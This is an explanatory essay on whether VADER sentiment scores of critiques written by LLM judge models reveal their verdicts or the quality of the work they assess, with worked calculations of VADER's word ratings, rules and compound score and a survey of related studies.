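# Does the tone of an AI-written critique reveal the judgement behind it? Sentiment scores, VADER and faithful explanation

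## Scores, critiques and tone: what is inferred from what

A judge model is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, asked to assess a piece of work such as a school essay, a computer program, a research paper or another model's answer. It usually returns a verdict (a score, a grade, or a choice between two works) and a critique, the text that explains or accompanies the verdict. Some researchers run the critique through a program that rates how positive or negative it sounds, and treat the resulting number as evidence of how the model judged the work, or of how good the work was. That inference depends on several assumptions, any of which can be false even when the others are true.

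Researchers call the general practice "LLM-as-a-judge". In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write it as the formula E ← P(x ⊕ C). The user joins the work x to a context C, which holds the instructions and any marking criteria. The model P continues that text piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. The user takes the evaluation E from the output, as a number, a yes or no, a choice, or a sentence.

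### What a judge model writes, and why

*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) graded eighth-graders' essays on whether computers benefit society, using a marking guide that ran from 1 to 6. One essay opens "People are probly on the computers chating there e-mail" and moves through games, holidays and trucks without arguing anything. ChatGPT gave it a 1. Its critique called the essay "an undeveloped response that offers very minimal support" and also cited fragmented language, vague details and a lack of awareness of the audience. Nearly all of those phrases appear in the marking guide's entry for a score of 1, which was part of the prompt. The harsh words in this critique therefore came from the guide at least as much as from the model.

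People ask for critiques for different reasons. A student needs to know what to fix, and a teacher facing a complaint needs grounds for the mark. Developers who use judge models to compare other models want something they can check, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists detailed rationales as a benefit of the method. Its sample prompt puts the reasoning before the score, which also suits developers who hope that a model will reach a better verdict if it writes out its analysis first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) makes that claim in its title. Writing the analysis first doesn't always help, though. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) compared several ways of grading answers in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. The official grader, which requires an explanation before the verdict, had the lowest macro F1 (a measure of classification accuracy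 with a maximum of 1), at 0.619. That was 0.062 below the result with the original rubric, though the comparison was exploratory and can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

A verdict can also come without a critique. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) requires a single integer from 0 to 100 "with no explanation". In peer review, a survey cited in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that 53% of reviewers use AI while reviewing, and the AAAI-26 conference officially used AI to write critiques without verdicts. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI-written review, with strengths and weaknesses but no score or recommendation. An author who wants to know how the system rated the paper has only the wording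 to go on, which makes it especially tempting to treat tone as a substitute for a score.

### From quality to sentiment score

The full chain runs from quality to judgement, verdict, critique, tone and finally sentiment score.

Quality means how good the work is by a standard outside the model, such as expert grades or a deliberately planted error. That standard is also a measurement, and experts disagree. Judgement means the process inside the model that produces the verdict, whatever the critique says about it. The verdict is the stated result, and different processes can produce the same one. In Kundu and Barbosa's data, human raters' scores rose steeply with essay length, while ChatGPT's hardly did. If a human rater and ChatGPT both gave an essay a 4, they probably reached that verdict in very different ways.

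The critique comes next in the chain, and good prose in it is weak evidence about any earlier step. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) point out in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* that a model can write a fluent, properly structured paper review without its judgement matching that of expert reviewers.

A critique has both a stance and a tone, which people often confuse. Stance is whether the critique is for or against the work, however it is worded, and tone is how positive or negative the wording sounds. Political scientists had the same problem measuring opinions from social media posts. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, and sentiment as positive or negative emotional valence. In his example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", the sentiment is positive but the stance is against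 Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" takes a clear side with no emotional wording. The survey *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) gives an example of a tweet that plainly opposes its target in neutral language.

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) tested how well tone alone predicts stance. People labelled more than 4,000 tweets on five topics, separately for stance and sentiment. The test was favourable to tone, because it used these human sentiment labels instead of a program's guesses and applied whichever rule worked better for each topic, "positive means for" or "positive means against". Predicting stance this way gave an average F-score of 53.1 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance and 58.0 for a simple classifier trained on short sequences of words and letters. Tone therefore helped predict stance, but less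 than the tweets' wording did. The score from tone was 61.0 for tweets that addressed the topic directly and 30.0 for tweets that gave an opinion on something else.

Critiques should be easier than tweets in this respect, since the purpose of a critique is to take a stance on a particular piece of work. But the warm language in a critique can still be about one thing (the student's effort) and the objection about another (the proof).

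The last link is the sentiment score, a tool's numerical estimate of a text's tone. Most of the studies at issue use VADER, which uses a list of words rated as positive or negative to compute a compound score between -1 and +1.

### Four premises

Getting from the number back to the model or the work takes some or all of these premises:

1. The sentiment score measures tone.
2. Tone follows the model's verdict.
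3. Tone follows the quality of the work.
4. The critique reports what produced the verdict.

Different conclusions need different premises. Someone who skims critiques to guess the grades needs only premise 2, or premises 1 and 2 if software does the skimming. A student who concludes from a warm critique that the answer was good is relying on premise 3. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) have this use in mind in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, a study of computer science grading, when they describe tone as an implicit signal of severity that helps students assess themselves. Premise 2 can't replace premise 3 here, because a model may write warmly about everything it scores highly and still give high scores to bad answers.

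Claims about the model's reasoning need premise 4. Suppose a critique complains sharply about grammar and the score is low. Concluding that the grammar lowered the score assumes that the complaint names a real cause, and a good match between tone and score doesn't establish that. Kundu and Barbosa's prompt asked for the score first and the explanation second, so the score was already in the text when the model began the critique. A model can write a stern critique to match a score of 1, whatever led to that score. If the prompt asks for the critique first, the critique can influence the score, but it could still leave out the factor that mattered most. Testing premise 4 takes experiments that alter a suspected cause and check whether the score changes.

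Three invented critiques show how the terms come apart.

| Critique | Verdict | Stance | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A lovely proof, beautifully laid out and a pleasure to read. Step 3 divides by zero, so the theorem does not follow." | 2 out of 10 | Against | Warm |
| "Hideous variable names, and the comments are a disgrace. The program passes every test." | 9 out of 10 | For | Harsh |
| "Line 4 skips the last item. Line 9 leaves the file open. Line 15 returns before saving." | 3 out of 10 | Against | Neutral |

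A tool that rated the critique of the proof as positive would be right about its tone. Premise 1 holds, but premises 2 and 3 fail. Teachers ask for critiques like this. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a rubric for feedback on middle-school maths questions in which "points out errors" and "maintains a positive tone" are separate yes-or-no criteria, and ideal feedback meets both. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) proposes two critiques for each grading decision: a detailed one for the instructor, with rubric evidence and possible alternative scores, and a shorter, constructive one for the student. Both critiques explain the same decision, so any difference in tone between them can't come from the judgement or the verdict.

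In the critique of the program, the harsh tone counts against premise 2, and even a close reading can't establish whether premise 4 is true. Perhaps the marking scheme excluded style and the program got the 9 for passing its tests, or perhaps the model gave the 9 for a reason that doesn't appear in the critique.

The neutral list gives a bad verdict in a neutral tone, so anyone who treats a sentiment score near zero as a middling grade will misread it. A reader can easily tell the verdict from the content, and software can try to do the same without measuring tone. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, used a program that tests whether one statement follows from another to infer the verdict from each critique. The program agreed with human annotators on 83.6% of critiques when it was reasonably confident and on 60.5% otherwise. Agreement ranged from 54% to 95% depending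 on which judge model wrote the critiques, though there were only 24 to 39 critiques per model. In principle, a critique's stance is a better guide to its verdict than its tone, but inferring the verdict from stance also produces errors.

### What a correlation measures

Premises 2 and 3 are claims that two quantities move together, and researchers usually test them with the Pearson correlation coefficient, r. To compute it for tone and score, take each critique's sentiment score and express it as a distance from the average sentiment score, in standard deviations (the typical size of such distances). Do the same for the verdicts. Multiply the two figures for each critique, then average the products:

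r = average of [(x − mean of x) / SD of x] × [(y − mean of y) / SD of y]

An r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, -1 means a falling line, and 0 means no linear relation. Kundu and Barbosa call values from 0.2 to 0.39 weak and values from 0.8 up very strong. If scores and tone both follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen essays also has the warmer critique about 60% of the time when r = 0.3 and about 80% when r = 0.8, compared with 50% by chance. So an r of 0.3 can be a real trend across 2,000 essays and still be nearly useless for guessing the grade of one of them. For comparison, the two human raters in Kundu and Barbosa's main essay task agreed with each other at r = 0.72.

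Another reason to test premise 3 directly is that tone can correlate with the verdict, and the verdict with quality, without tone correlating with quality. If the first two correlations are both 0.5, the correlation between tone and quality can lie anywhere from -0.5 to 1. If they are both 0.8, it can still be as low as 0.28.

The formula also subtracts each average, so r doesn't depend on the averages. Suppose one judge model's critiques get sentiment scores of -0.9, -0.8 and -0.7 for essays it marks 1, 2 and 3, and another's get +0.7, +0.8 and +0.9 for the same marks. Both have r = 1, even though the first model's critiques are all strongly negative and the second's are all strongly positive.

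The same thing happens with grades, where the average level reflects a judge's leniency or severity. Zhao and colleagues compared three judge models with a human instructor on 3,041 student answers. The models' correlations with the instructor were nearly equal, from 0.785 to 0.815, but their average marks differed. On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek's model averaged 0.55 points below the instructor, Qwen's averaged 1.28 above, and Gemini's average was almost the same as the instructor's. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave accepted papers a median of 6 and rejected ones a median of 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave medians of 8 and 6. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, found that using other judge models raised every score by a roughly constant amount and did not change the ranking. In the maths exam study, the prompt that correlated best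 with human totals marked too strictly, while a more lenient prompt had the smallest average error.

Kundu and Barbosa inferred the tone of the critiques from how strongly their sentiment correlated with the scores. They took ChatGPT's low correlations (0.13 to 0.33) as a sign of harshness, and the higher ones for Meta's Llama 2 (0.42 to 0.54) as a sign of a moderately positive tone. Their own averages contradict that reading. Across whole critiques, Llama's correlation was nearly the same on the essays about computers (0.54) as on a second set about patience (0.50), but the average compound sentiment score was about +0.8 on the first set and about -0.4 on the second.

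## How VADER turns a text into a number

The averages of +0.8 and -0.4 in Kundu and Barbosa's study are compound scores from VADER, a free program that C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote for social media posts. The name stands for Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning, where valence means how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. VADER looks up each word in a list of ratings, adjusts the ratings with a few rules about grammar and punctuation, adds them up and converts the total to a number between -1 and +1. It uses no language model, and anyone with the list and a calculator can reproduce a score by hand.

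### The word list

To build VADER's word list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) started with three older lists (LIWC, ANEW and the General Inquirer) and added emoticons, abbreviations such as "LOL" and slang such as "meh", for a total of more than 9,000 candidates. Ten people hired through the micro-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each candidate from -4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive) without seeing it in a sentence. Hutto and Gilbert kept candidates with a non-zero average rating and a standard deviation below 2.5, which left just over 7,500 entries. "Okay" is rated 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1, "sucks" -1.5 and "horrible" -2.5.

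Hutto and Gilbert required each rater to score at least 80% on a college-level reading test and 90% on a training exercise in rating sentiment. Every batch of 25 items contained five with known ratings, and they discarded the batch if a rater was too far off on three of those five. They also asked raters to choose the rating that "most other people" would choose, because pilot tests had shown that this wording reduced the spread of the ratings. The ten ratings for each item are therefore closer to guesses at the consensus than to the raters' own reactions.

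The limit of 2.5 is fairly loose for a scale that runs from -4 to +4. If five raters gave a word +3 and the other five gave it -1, the word would stay on the list at +1. The lexicon file stores the spread and the individual ratings, but according to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, the program uses only the average, so two words with the same average count equally even if the raters agreed on one and were divided on the other.

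sentibank's *VADER*, an outside check of the list, counts 7,517 entries, about 4,200 of them negative and 3,300 positive. It also found 15 duplicates, including an emoticon with one rating of 1.2 and another of -2.9. Errors like that hardly matter for critiques of essays or proofs, which rarely contain emoticons. A bigger limitation is that each word has a single rating, whatever it means in the sentence. Hutto and Gilbert themselves give the example of "catch", which is bad news in a contract and neutral in a fisherman's net, when they discuss tools that try to tell such senses apart. VADER doesn't try.

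### The rules

To find the rules, Hutto and Gilbert used another sentiment program to pick the 400 most positive and 400 most negative tweets out of 10,000. Two experts then scored all 800, and Hutto and Gilbert analysed which features of the text made the sentiment seem stronger or weaker.

VADER's developers measured how capitals, exclamation marks and degree words like "extremely" affect a tweet's sentiment. They took 30 tweets, such as "Yay. Another good phone interview.", and made versions that added these features. They mixed the resulting 200 tweets with 800 others and had 30 people rate them all. On average, capitals made a tweet's sentiment 0.733 points stronger, a degree word 0.293 points and a first exclamation mark 0.291 points.

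A version of VADER comes with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the constants it uses:

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Degree words | "Very", "extremely", "slightly" and the like, up to three words before a rated word | Rating becomes 0.293 stronger or weaker; 95% of that from two words away, 90% from three |
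| Capitals | A rated word in capitals, when some other words are not | Rating becomes 0.733 stronger |
| Negation | "Not", "never", "without", "isn't" and the like, up to three words before a rated word | Rating × -0.74 |
| "But" | The first "but" in the text | Earlier ratings × 0.5, later ratings × 1.5 |
| Exclamation marks | Any in the text, up to four | Sum moves 0.292 further from zero for each |
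| Question marks | Two or more in the text | Sum moves further from zero: by 0.36 for two, 0.54 for three, 0.96 for four or more |

VADER also has a few extras, such as fixed ratings for the phrases "kiss of death" (-1.5) and "cut the mustard" (+2). Words that aren't on the list or in a rule count as zero.

Some of VADER's constants have better support than others. In the experiment, a second exclamation mark added 0.215 and a third 0.208, but the code adds 0.292 for each one. Hutto and Gilbert give no measurement of the effect of "but" or of negation. They do report that checking the three words before a rated word catches nearly 90% of the cases in which a negation reverses the meaning. That supports the three-word window, but not the multiplier of -0.74. This gap matters for scoring critiques, where "but" and "not" affect the meaning much more than capitals and exclamation marks do.

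The multiplier also produces some odd scores. "Not good" comes to 1.9 × -0.74 = -1.41, and "not great" to 3.1 × -0.74 = -2.29, nearly as bad as "horrible". Many English speakers would call "not great" milder than "not good". "Not very good" comes to -1.62, so "very" makes the criticism harsher here, though it softens it in ordinary speech. "Not horrible" comes to +1.85, almost the same as "good". In the sample results in ecosyste.ms' *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, a copy of the project's README file, "At least it isn't a horrible book" gets 0.431 and "The book was good" gets 0.4404.

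A negation more than three words before a sentiment word has no effect. In "The evidence does not seem to be very good", "not" is five words before "good", so VADER counts only "very good" and gives the sentence a score of about +0.49.

Two details of the code matter more as a text gets longer. The "but" rule applies once, to the entire text. If the first sentence of a critique contains a "but", the program multiplies every rating in the later sentences by 1.5. When a word occurs more than once, the NLTK code finds its position by searching from the start of the text, so it applies the degree words and negations near the first occurrence to every repetition. In "The structure is good. The evidence is not good.", the second "good" should count as -1.41, but the program checks the words around the first "good", finds no negation and counts +1.9 again. The text scores about +0.70. With the two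 sentences in the opposite order, the program negates both words and the text scores about -0.59. Critiques tend to reuse a small number of evaluative words, so this error is probably common in them.

### From the sum to the compound score

Once the program has the adjusted sum s, it computes

compound score = s / √(s² + 15)

The result always lies between -1 and +1 and has the same sign as s. The code's only explanation of the 15 is a comment that it approximates the maximum expected value. Near zero, the score rises by about 0.26 for each point in the sum, but the curve flattens farther out. Sums of 1, 4, 8 and 16 give scores of 0.25, 0.72, 0.90 and 0.97. Doubling the praise in an already warm text therefore barely changes its score. Because s is a total, not an average, a critique can also reach the flat part of the curve just by being long.

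Two short invented critiques show the whole calculation. Both take every word other than "good" and "great" as unrated.

The first is "The structure is good, but the evidence is not great". "Good" starts at 1.9, and the "but" after it halves that to 0.95. "Great" starts at 3.1, the "not" turns it into -2.29, and the "but" before it multiplies that by 1.5, giving -3.44. The sum is 0.95 - 3.44 = -2.49, and the compound score is -2.49 / √(6.2 + 15), or about -0.54.

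That seems a reasonable score for a critique with more complaint than praise, but it depends heavily on the word "but". If the writer uses "however", which VADER's rules don't cover, the sum is 1.9 - 2.29 = -0.39 and the score is only about -0.10. If the writer keeps "but" and swaps the clauses ("The evidence is not great, but the structure is good"), the score is about +0.40. Some difference is justified, because people do put the point that matters most to them after a "but". Still, the same two opinions about the same work can score anywhere from -0.54 to +0.40 depending on how the writer joins them.

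The README contains a very similar critique that can be used to check this arithmetic. It calls a plot good and then, after a "but", calls the characters "uncompelling" and the dialogue "not great". The same arithmetic gives exactly its published score of -0.7042 if "uncompelling" has a rating of -0.9.

The second critique is "A great topic and a good structure; the proof assumes what it sets out to show". It contains no negation or "but", so the ratings for "great" (3.1) and "good" (1.9) are added unchanged. The sum is 5.0, and the compound score is 5 / √40, or about +0.79. The objection contains no rated words, so it doesn't lower the score, even though it means the proof fails. Replacing the semicolon with "but" lowers the score only to +0.54, because this halves the praise but there is no rated word after "but" to strengthen.

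As with the critique of the proof that divides by zero, the score fits the tone but not the stance. Such scores are also typical in real studies. Kundu and Barbosa found an average of +0.8 for Llama's critiques of the essays about computers, and a text can reach that score with a sum of only about 5.2. One "great" and one "good" add up to nearly that much.

### Positive, neutral and negative proportions

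VADER also returns the shares of the text that are positive, neutral and negative. These add up to 1, apart from rounding. An unrated word contributes 1 to the neutral total. A rated word contributes 1 plus the size of its adjusted rating to the positive or negative total, so a plain "great" counts as much as 4.1 neutral words. VADER adds any emphasis from punctuation to the larger of the positive and negative totals.

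In the first critique, "good" contributes 1.95 to the positive side, "not great" contributes 4.44 to the negative side, and the other eight words contribute 8. The proportions are about 0.14 positive, 0.56 neutral and 0.31 negative. The second critique comes out at 0.37 positive, 0.63 neutral and 0 negative. (The program ignores one-letter words, so its two "a"s don't count.)

A flat description and a mixture of praise and blame can both get compound scores near zero, so the compound score alone can't distinguish them, but the proportions can. A critique with no rated words gets a compound score of 0 and is entirely neutral. The "however" version of the first critique gets -0.10, but it is about 0.20 positive and 0.23 negative.

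The README is wrong about how VADER calculates these proportions. According to its notes on scoring, they reflect each word's raw category and ignore the rules for negation, degree words and so on. But its sample output for "VADER is not smart, handsome, nor funny." is 0.0 positive and 0.646 negative. All three adjectives are positive in VADER's word list, so the program must have applied the negation before calculating the proportions. The NLTK code also applies negation first.

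### What counts as positive

Researchers who want to report what share of texts is positive need a cut-off. The README counts a compound score of 0.05 or more as positive, -0.05 or less as negative, and anything between as neutral. Hutto and Gilbert used the same thresholds in their paper. However, the *About the Scoring* page in vaderSentiment's online documentation gives the cut-offs as 0.5 and -0.5. This looks like a slip, since vaderSentiment-js, a JavaScript version of the program, has nearly the same text with 0.05. But researchers who follow the documentation page will use 0.5 without realising it may be a mistake.

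A text needs a sum of only about 0.2 to score 0.05, so a single "okay" is more than enough. To score 0.5, it needs a sum of about 2.24. A single "great" is enough for that, with a score of 0.62, but a single "good" scores only 0.44.

The README's 16 sample sentences show the effect on a reported share:

| Cut-off | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 13 (81%) | 0 | 3 |
| ±0.5 | 9 (56%) | 4 | 3 |

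The four sentences that change category are all mild approval, such as "The book was only kind of good" and "Not bad at all". Judge models could easily produce a lot of text in that range. In an extreme case, if a model wrote 100 short critiques, each with one "good" and no other rated word, all of them would count as positive under one cut-off and none under the other. A reported share of positive critiques therefore means little without the cut-off. Correlations avoid this problem because they use the compound score directly.

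### The original validation

Hutto and Gilbert evaluated VADER on 4,000 tweets plus 200 that they wrote to test its rules. Twenty people rated each tweet, and the average rating was treated as the correct score. VADER's scores correlated with those averages at r = 0.881, almost the same as individual human raters' scores (r = 0.888).

They also sorted the tweets into positive, neutral and negative with the ±0.05 thresholds and calculated F1, which combines precision and recall. For the positive category, for example, precision is the share of tweets VADER labelled positive that really were positive, and recall is the share of all positive tweets that it labelled positive. VADER scored 0.96 and individual humans 0.84.

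VADER beat individual people at judging how tweets sound to people, but it had an advantage in predicting what a group would say. The correct answer was the average of twenty people's ratings, which smooths out individual quirks. VADER's word ratings are also averages, taken over ten people from the same website who had been through similar training. The result is still good evidence that VADER measures the tone of tweets well, but not that it understands them better than a human reader does.

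Hutto and Gilbert compared VADER with seven other word lists and with the machine-learning classifiers of the time. They gave every rival method the same grammar rules to keep the comparison fair. Adding the rules improved correlations by 5.2% on average and F1 by 2.1%, so most of the performance comes from the word ratings and only a little from the handling of "but", "not" and exclamation marks. The rules have no effect on an objection that contains no rated words, like the main one in the critique of the circular proof.

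The paper also covers film reviews, product reviews and New York Times opinion pieces, which are closer to critiques than tweets are. According to sentibank, VADER had the highest F1 of all the word lists on each of them, though the best word list can still make a lot of mistakes. Hutto and Gilbert's claim that VADER matches or beats individual human raters applies only to tweets.

Even these tests used single sentences or fragments. The film set has 10,605 snippets from 2,000 reviews, the product set 3,708 snippets from 309 customer reviews, and the newspaper set 5,190 snippets from 500 articles. People rated the individual snippets, so the results can't show how well one score for a complete review would match a reader's impression of it. The README's demonstration for longer texts breaks them into sentences and scores each one separately. None of the original tests covered scoring a four-paragraph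 critique in one piece.

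## Where VADER misreads a critique, and what other tools do

Critiques are a hard case for premise 1, that the sentiment score measures tone, because they often run to several paragraphs, describe someone else's work and quote from it. Most of the problems below follow from VADER's word list and code. The evidence on how much these problems matter comes mainly from other kinds of text, such as annual reports, developers' comments and product surveys. Exact scores for invented sentences are calculated by treating words without a known rating as unrated.

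### Length and position

The compound score is calculated from the total of the word scores, so a long text can get an extreme score from a mild mixture of praise and blame. "Great examples, horrible spelling" has a total of 3.1 - 2.5 = 0.6 and a compound score of 0.15. A critique with ten such pairs has a total of 6 and a compound score of 0.84, although the balance of praise and blame is the same. Compound scores also bunch near -1 and 1 (totals of 10 and 20 give 0.93 and 0.98), so for long critiques they mostly show whether the total is positive or negative.

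*Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (Weitl-Harms and Hastings, 2026) reports this bunching in a survey used to compare sentiment tools. Fifty computer science students each chose five words to describe a programming project, and most of them explained their choices. Three annotators rated each student's complete answer from 0 to 1 and on average placed 30 of the 50 in the top fifth of the scale. VADER scored 40 in that range. Its scores still correlated with the human ratings at r = 0.78, so in answers this short the bunching distorted the level of the scores more than their order.

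The "but" rule also distorts the score more in a long text. If the complaints in a critique add up to -4, the score is -0.72 without a "but", -0.84 if the only "but" comes before them and -0.46 if it comes after.

The NLTK version's mistake with repeated words can cause larger errors. "The thesis is not good. The examples are good, and the ending is good." should score about +0.53 but gets -0.74. *Text Analysis*, a walk-through of the NLTK code, includes a comment that questions the lookup responsible and suggests the usual way to track each word's position.

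### Subject matter

"The essay explains how her grandfather died in the war" is a plain description, but VADER gives it a negative score because "died" and "war" have negative ratings. A model can hardly review an essay about a war without such words, so even a very favourable critique can get a low score.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) offers a good test of this effect. Keeman wrote 192 short stories that each evoke one of eight emotions through events alone, without naming it. Each has a neutral counterpart with the same characters and setting and a similar length. In one story a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, and in the counterpart the fund has grown by four percent. By Keeman's figures, VADER scores a randomly chosen emotional story lower than a randomly chosen neutral one about 69% of the time.

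None of the strongly rated words in the stories named an emotion, so that result doesn't show successful emotion detection. The most frequent were "hand", "block" and "clean", and "wrong", "death" and "died" were also common. The scores didn't follow the intended emotions either. Stories of amazement had a median score of -0.45 and stories of admiration -0.19, while rage, grief and loathing all had medians slightly above zero. This is partly because Keeman set even the positive stories in situations such as medical failure and financial betrayal. The same problem arises when a critique praises an essay about something terrible.

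The simplest way to keep topic words from skewing the scores is to compare only critiques of works on the same topic. Kundu and Barbosa's average of +0.8 came from critiques of essays on whether computers benefit society. "Benefit" is a positive word in VADER's list, so a judge model would have raised the score just by repeating the question.

### Technical words

"The argument contains no error" is high praise for a proof, but VADER gives it a negative score. Both "argument" and "error" have negative ratings, and the negation list in Hutto and colleagues' code omits "no". The code also has a rule apparently meant for phrases like "never so good", but it applies to "so" or "this" alone as well. As a result, "this error" can count 25% more than "the error".

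Finance researchers encountered this problem years before judge models existed. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied a general list of negative words from Harvard to 50,115 annual reports by American companies. Words that aren't normally negative in finance made up 73.8% of the negative count. These words included "tax", "cost", "liability" and the "vice" in "vice-president".

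Such words can cause two problems. If they appear about equally in every report, they add noise and weaken any real relationship between tone and other quantities. Words like "mine" and "cancer" are worse, because they identify the company's industry and can produce a relationship that has nothing to do with tone. Critiques can have both problems. In a set of only code reviews, "error" is mostly noise. In a mix of code reviews and critiques of history essays, it makes the programs look more harshly judged, and if they also get lower marks, tone will appear to follow the score.

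Loughran and McDonald built their own list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance. Companies that used more of these words had lower returns in the days after filing, a pattern the Harvard list didn't show. A list for critiques might help in the same way, but building one would take work, since vaderSentiment's documentation recommends ten independent raters for each new word. Lists also go out of date. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, a later study, found that the negative words on Loughran and McDonald's list became less negative over time in annual reports.

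Software developers' vocabulary causes similar problems. In *On Negative Results when using Sentiment Analysis Tools for Software Engineering Research*, Jongeling, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) tested four tools on 262 developer comments that human annotators had labelled consistently. The tools' agreement with those labels, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. One pair of tools agreed with each other less than chance would predict. VADER wasn't among the four (the tool called "NLTK" in that study is a different classifier), but the difficult examples would be hard for any word list. One comment reported that a developer had "committed your patch", where both "commit" and "patch" are technical terms. Another said that a memory leak was gone and ended with "Thanks!" All four annotators labelled it with "love", but three tools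 rated it negative and the other neutral.

The choice of tool also affected research findings. Jongeling and colleagues repeated two published studies with different tools and couldn't confirm the original results. Tools made for software text don't fully solve this problem. *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* compared several of them, partly on 600 hand-labelled documents, and found that they could still lead to contradictory results unless researchers tuned or retrained them for the platform.

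### Suggestions, quotations and formatting

Polite critics often describe the essay they would have liked to read. "This would be a great essay with good evidence" means that the evidence isn't good, but VADER has no rule for "would", so it adds the two positive words and returns +0.79. Loughran and McDonald noticed that companies do something similar in their reports, often describing bad news in positive words ("did not benefit") but rarely describing good news in negative ones. VADER can handle a nearby "not" like this one.

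VADER treats "despite" as a negation. It therefore scores "Despite good evidence, the essay wanders" at -0.34, the same as a sentence with "not good" in it, even though the critic is praising the evidence.

Quotation also causes errors, because VADER doesn't separate the critic's words from the student's. The comment "The opening line, 'I ate a horrible lunch', states the topic" is neutral, but it scores -0.54. A critique that quotes an angry essay at length will score as negative even if the judge model's own words are neutral.

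Formatting also affects the score. The NLTK code removes common punctuation from the edges of a word before looking it up, but it doesn't remove asterisks. Language models often put double asterisks around words to make them bold, and a "great" written that way counts as unrated. Curly apostrophes are a bigger problem because the program doesn't recognise "isn't" as a negation when it's written with one. "The evidence isn't good" scores -0.34 with a straight apostrophe and +0.44 with a curly one. Researchers can avoid both errors by converting critiques to plain text first.

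Translation can also change VADER's score. If two translators render the same foreign sentence as "The proof is okay" and "The proof is good", VADER scores them 0.23 and 0.44. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) worked with Swedish conversations translated into English by Google Translate, and they warn that translation may have removed subtle signs of discomfort.

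### Tone toward what?

Even when VADER gets the tone right, it can also be a poor guide to what a text implies about its subject. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) use the term "regard" for whether a text makes a person or group look good or bad. In their examples, where XYZ stands for a name, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

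People labelled 302 sentences by early language models for sentiment and regard. VADER's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the human sentiment labels, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the regard labels. VADER's correlation with regard was 0.61, close to the product of the other two, so both the step from VADER's scores to sentiment and the step from sentiment to regard lost some information. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Sheng and colleagues left out sentences that VADER had scored as neutral.

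VADER did worst on sentences about people's jobs, where its correlation with regard was 0.54, compared with 0.69 for sentences about how people were seen. Descriptions of jobs contain fewer adjectives and leave the judgement to the reader. VADER and a second tool both rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. Critiques that only list faults, such as "Line 9 leaves the file open", also leave the judgement to the reader.

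### Scoring sentence by sentence

Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results removes most of the effect of length. It also limits the effect of each "but" to its own sentence, and VADER usually scores a repeated word in the right context. However, every sentence has the same weight. In a ten-sentence critique, the statement that the theorem is false counts for a tenth of the score, and sentences without rated words pull the average toward zero.

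Weitl-Harms and Hastings tried a similar method on the students' answers. They scored each chosen word and its explanation separately, then averaged. VADER's scores now bunched in the middle, with 35 of the 50 between 0.4 and 0.6 and none in the top fifth. These are the correlations with the human ratings for VADER, a classifier trained on tweets (Twitter-RoBERTa) and two language models:

| Scorer | Whole answer | Average of parts |
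|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.78 | -0.05 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The two near-zero figures are hard to believe. On the 250 individual word-and-explanation pairs, VADER correlated with the annotators at 0.64 and Twitter-RoBERTa at 0.80, and averaging shouldn't normally remove that much agreement. In a second survey, about software for managing grasshoppers, VADER reached about 0.70 with either method. A mistake in matching scores to students could explain the near-zero figures, though that is only a guess. The comparison also favours the language models, which saw each word together with its explanation.

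Averaging VADER scores can't recover meaning that VADER missed in individual sentences. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models imitate interviews and tweets by speakers of the dialect. The models' sentences averaged between 0.146 and 0.260 on VADER's scale, more positive than the 0.135 for real speakers. But when the researchers read a sample of the imitation interviews, they found stereotyped stories of absent fathers, poverty and gangs.

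### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and uses the surrounding words, so it can handle a distant "not" or an unusual phrase better than a fixed word list. In the students' survey, Twitter-RoBERTa did modestly better than VADER on whole answers. In Keeman's test, a classifier trained on Reddit comments rated the emotional story as more emotional than the neutral one in about 73% of random pairs.

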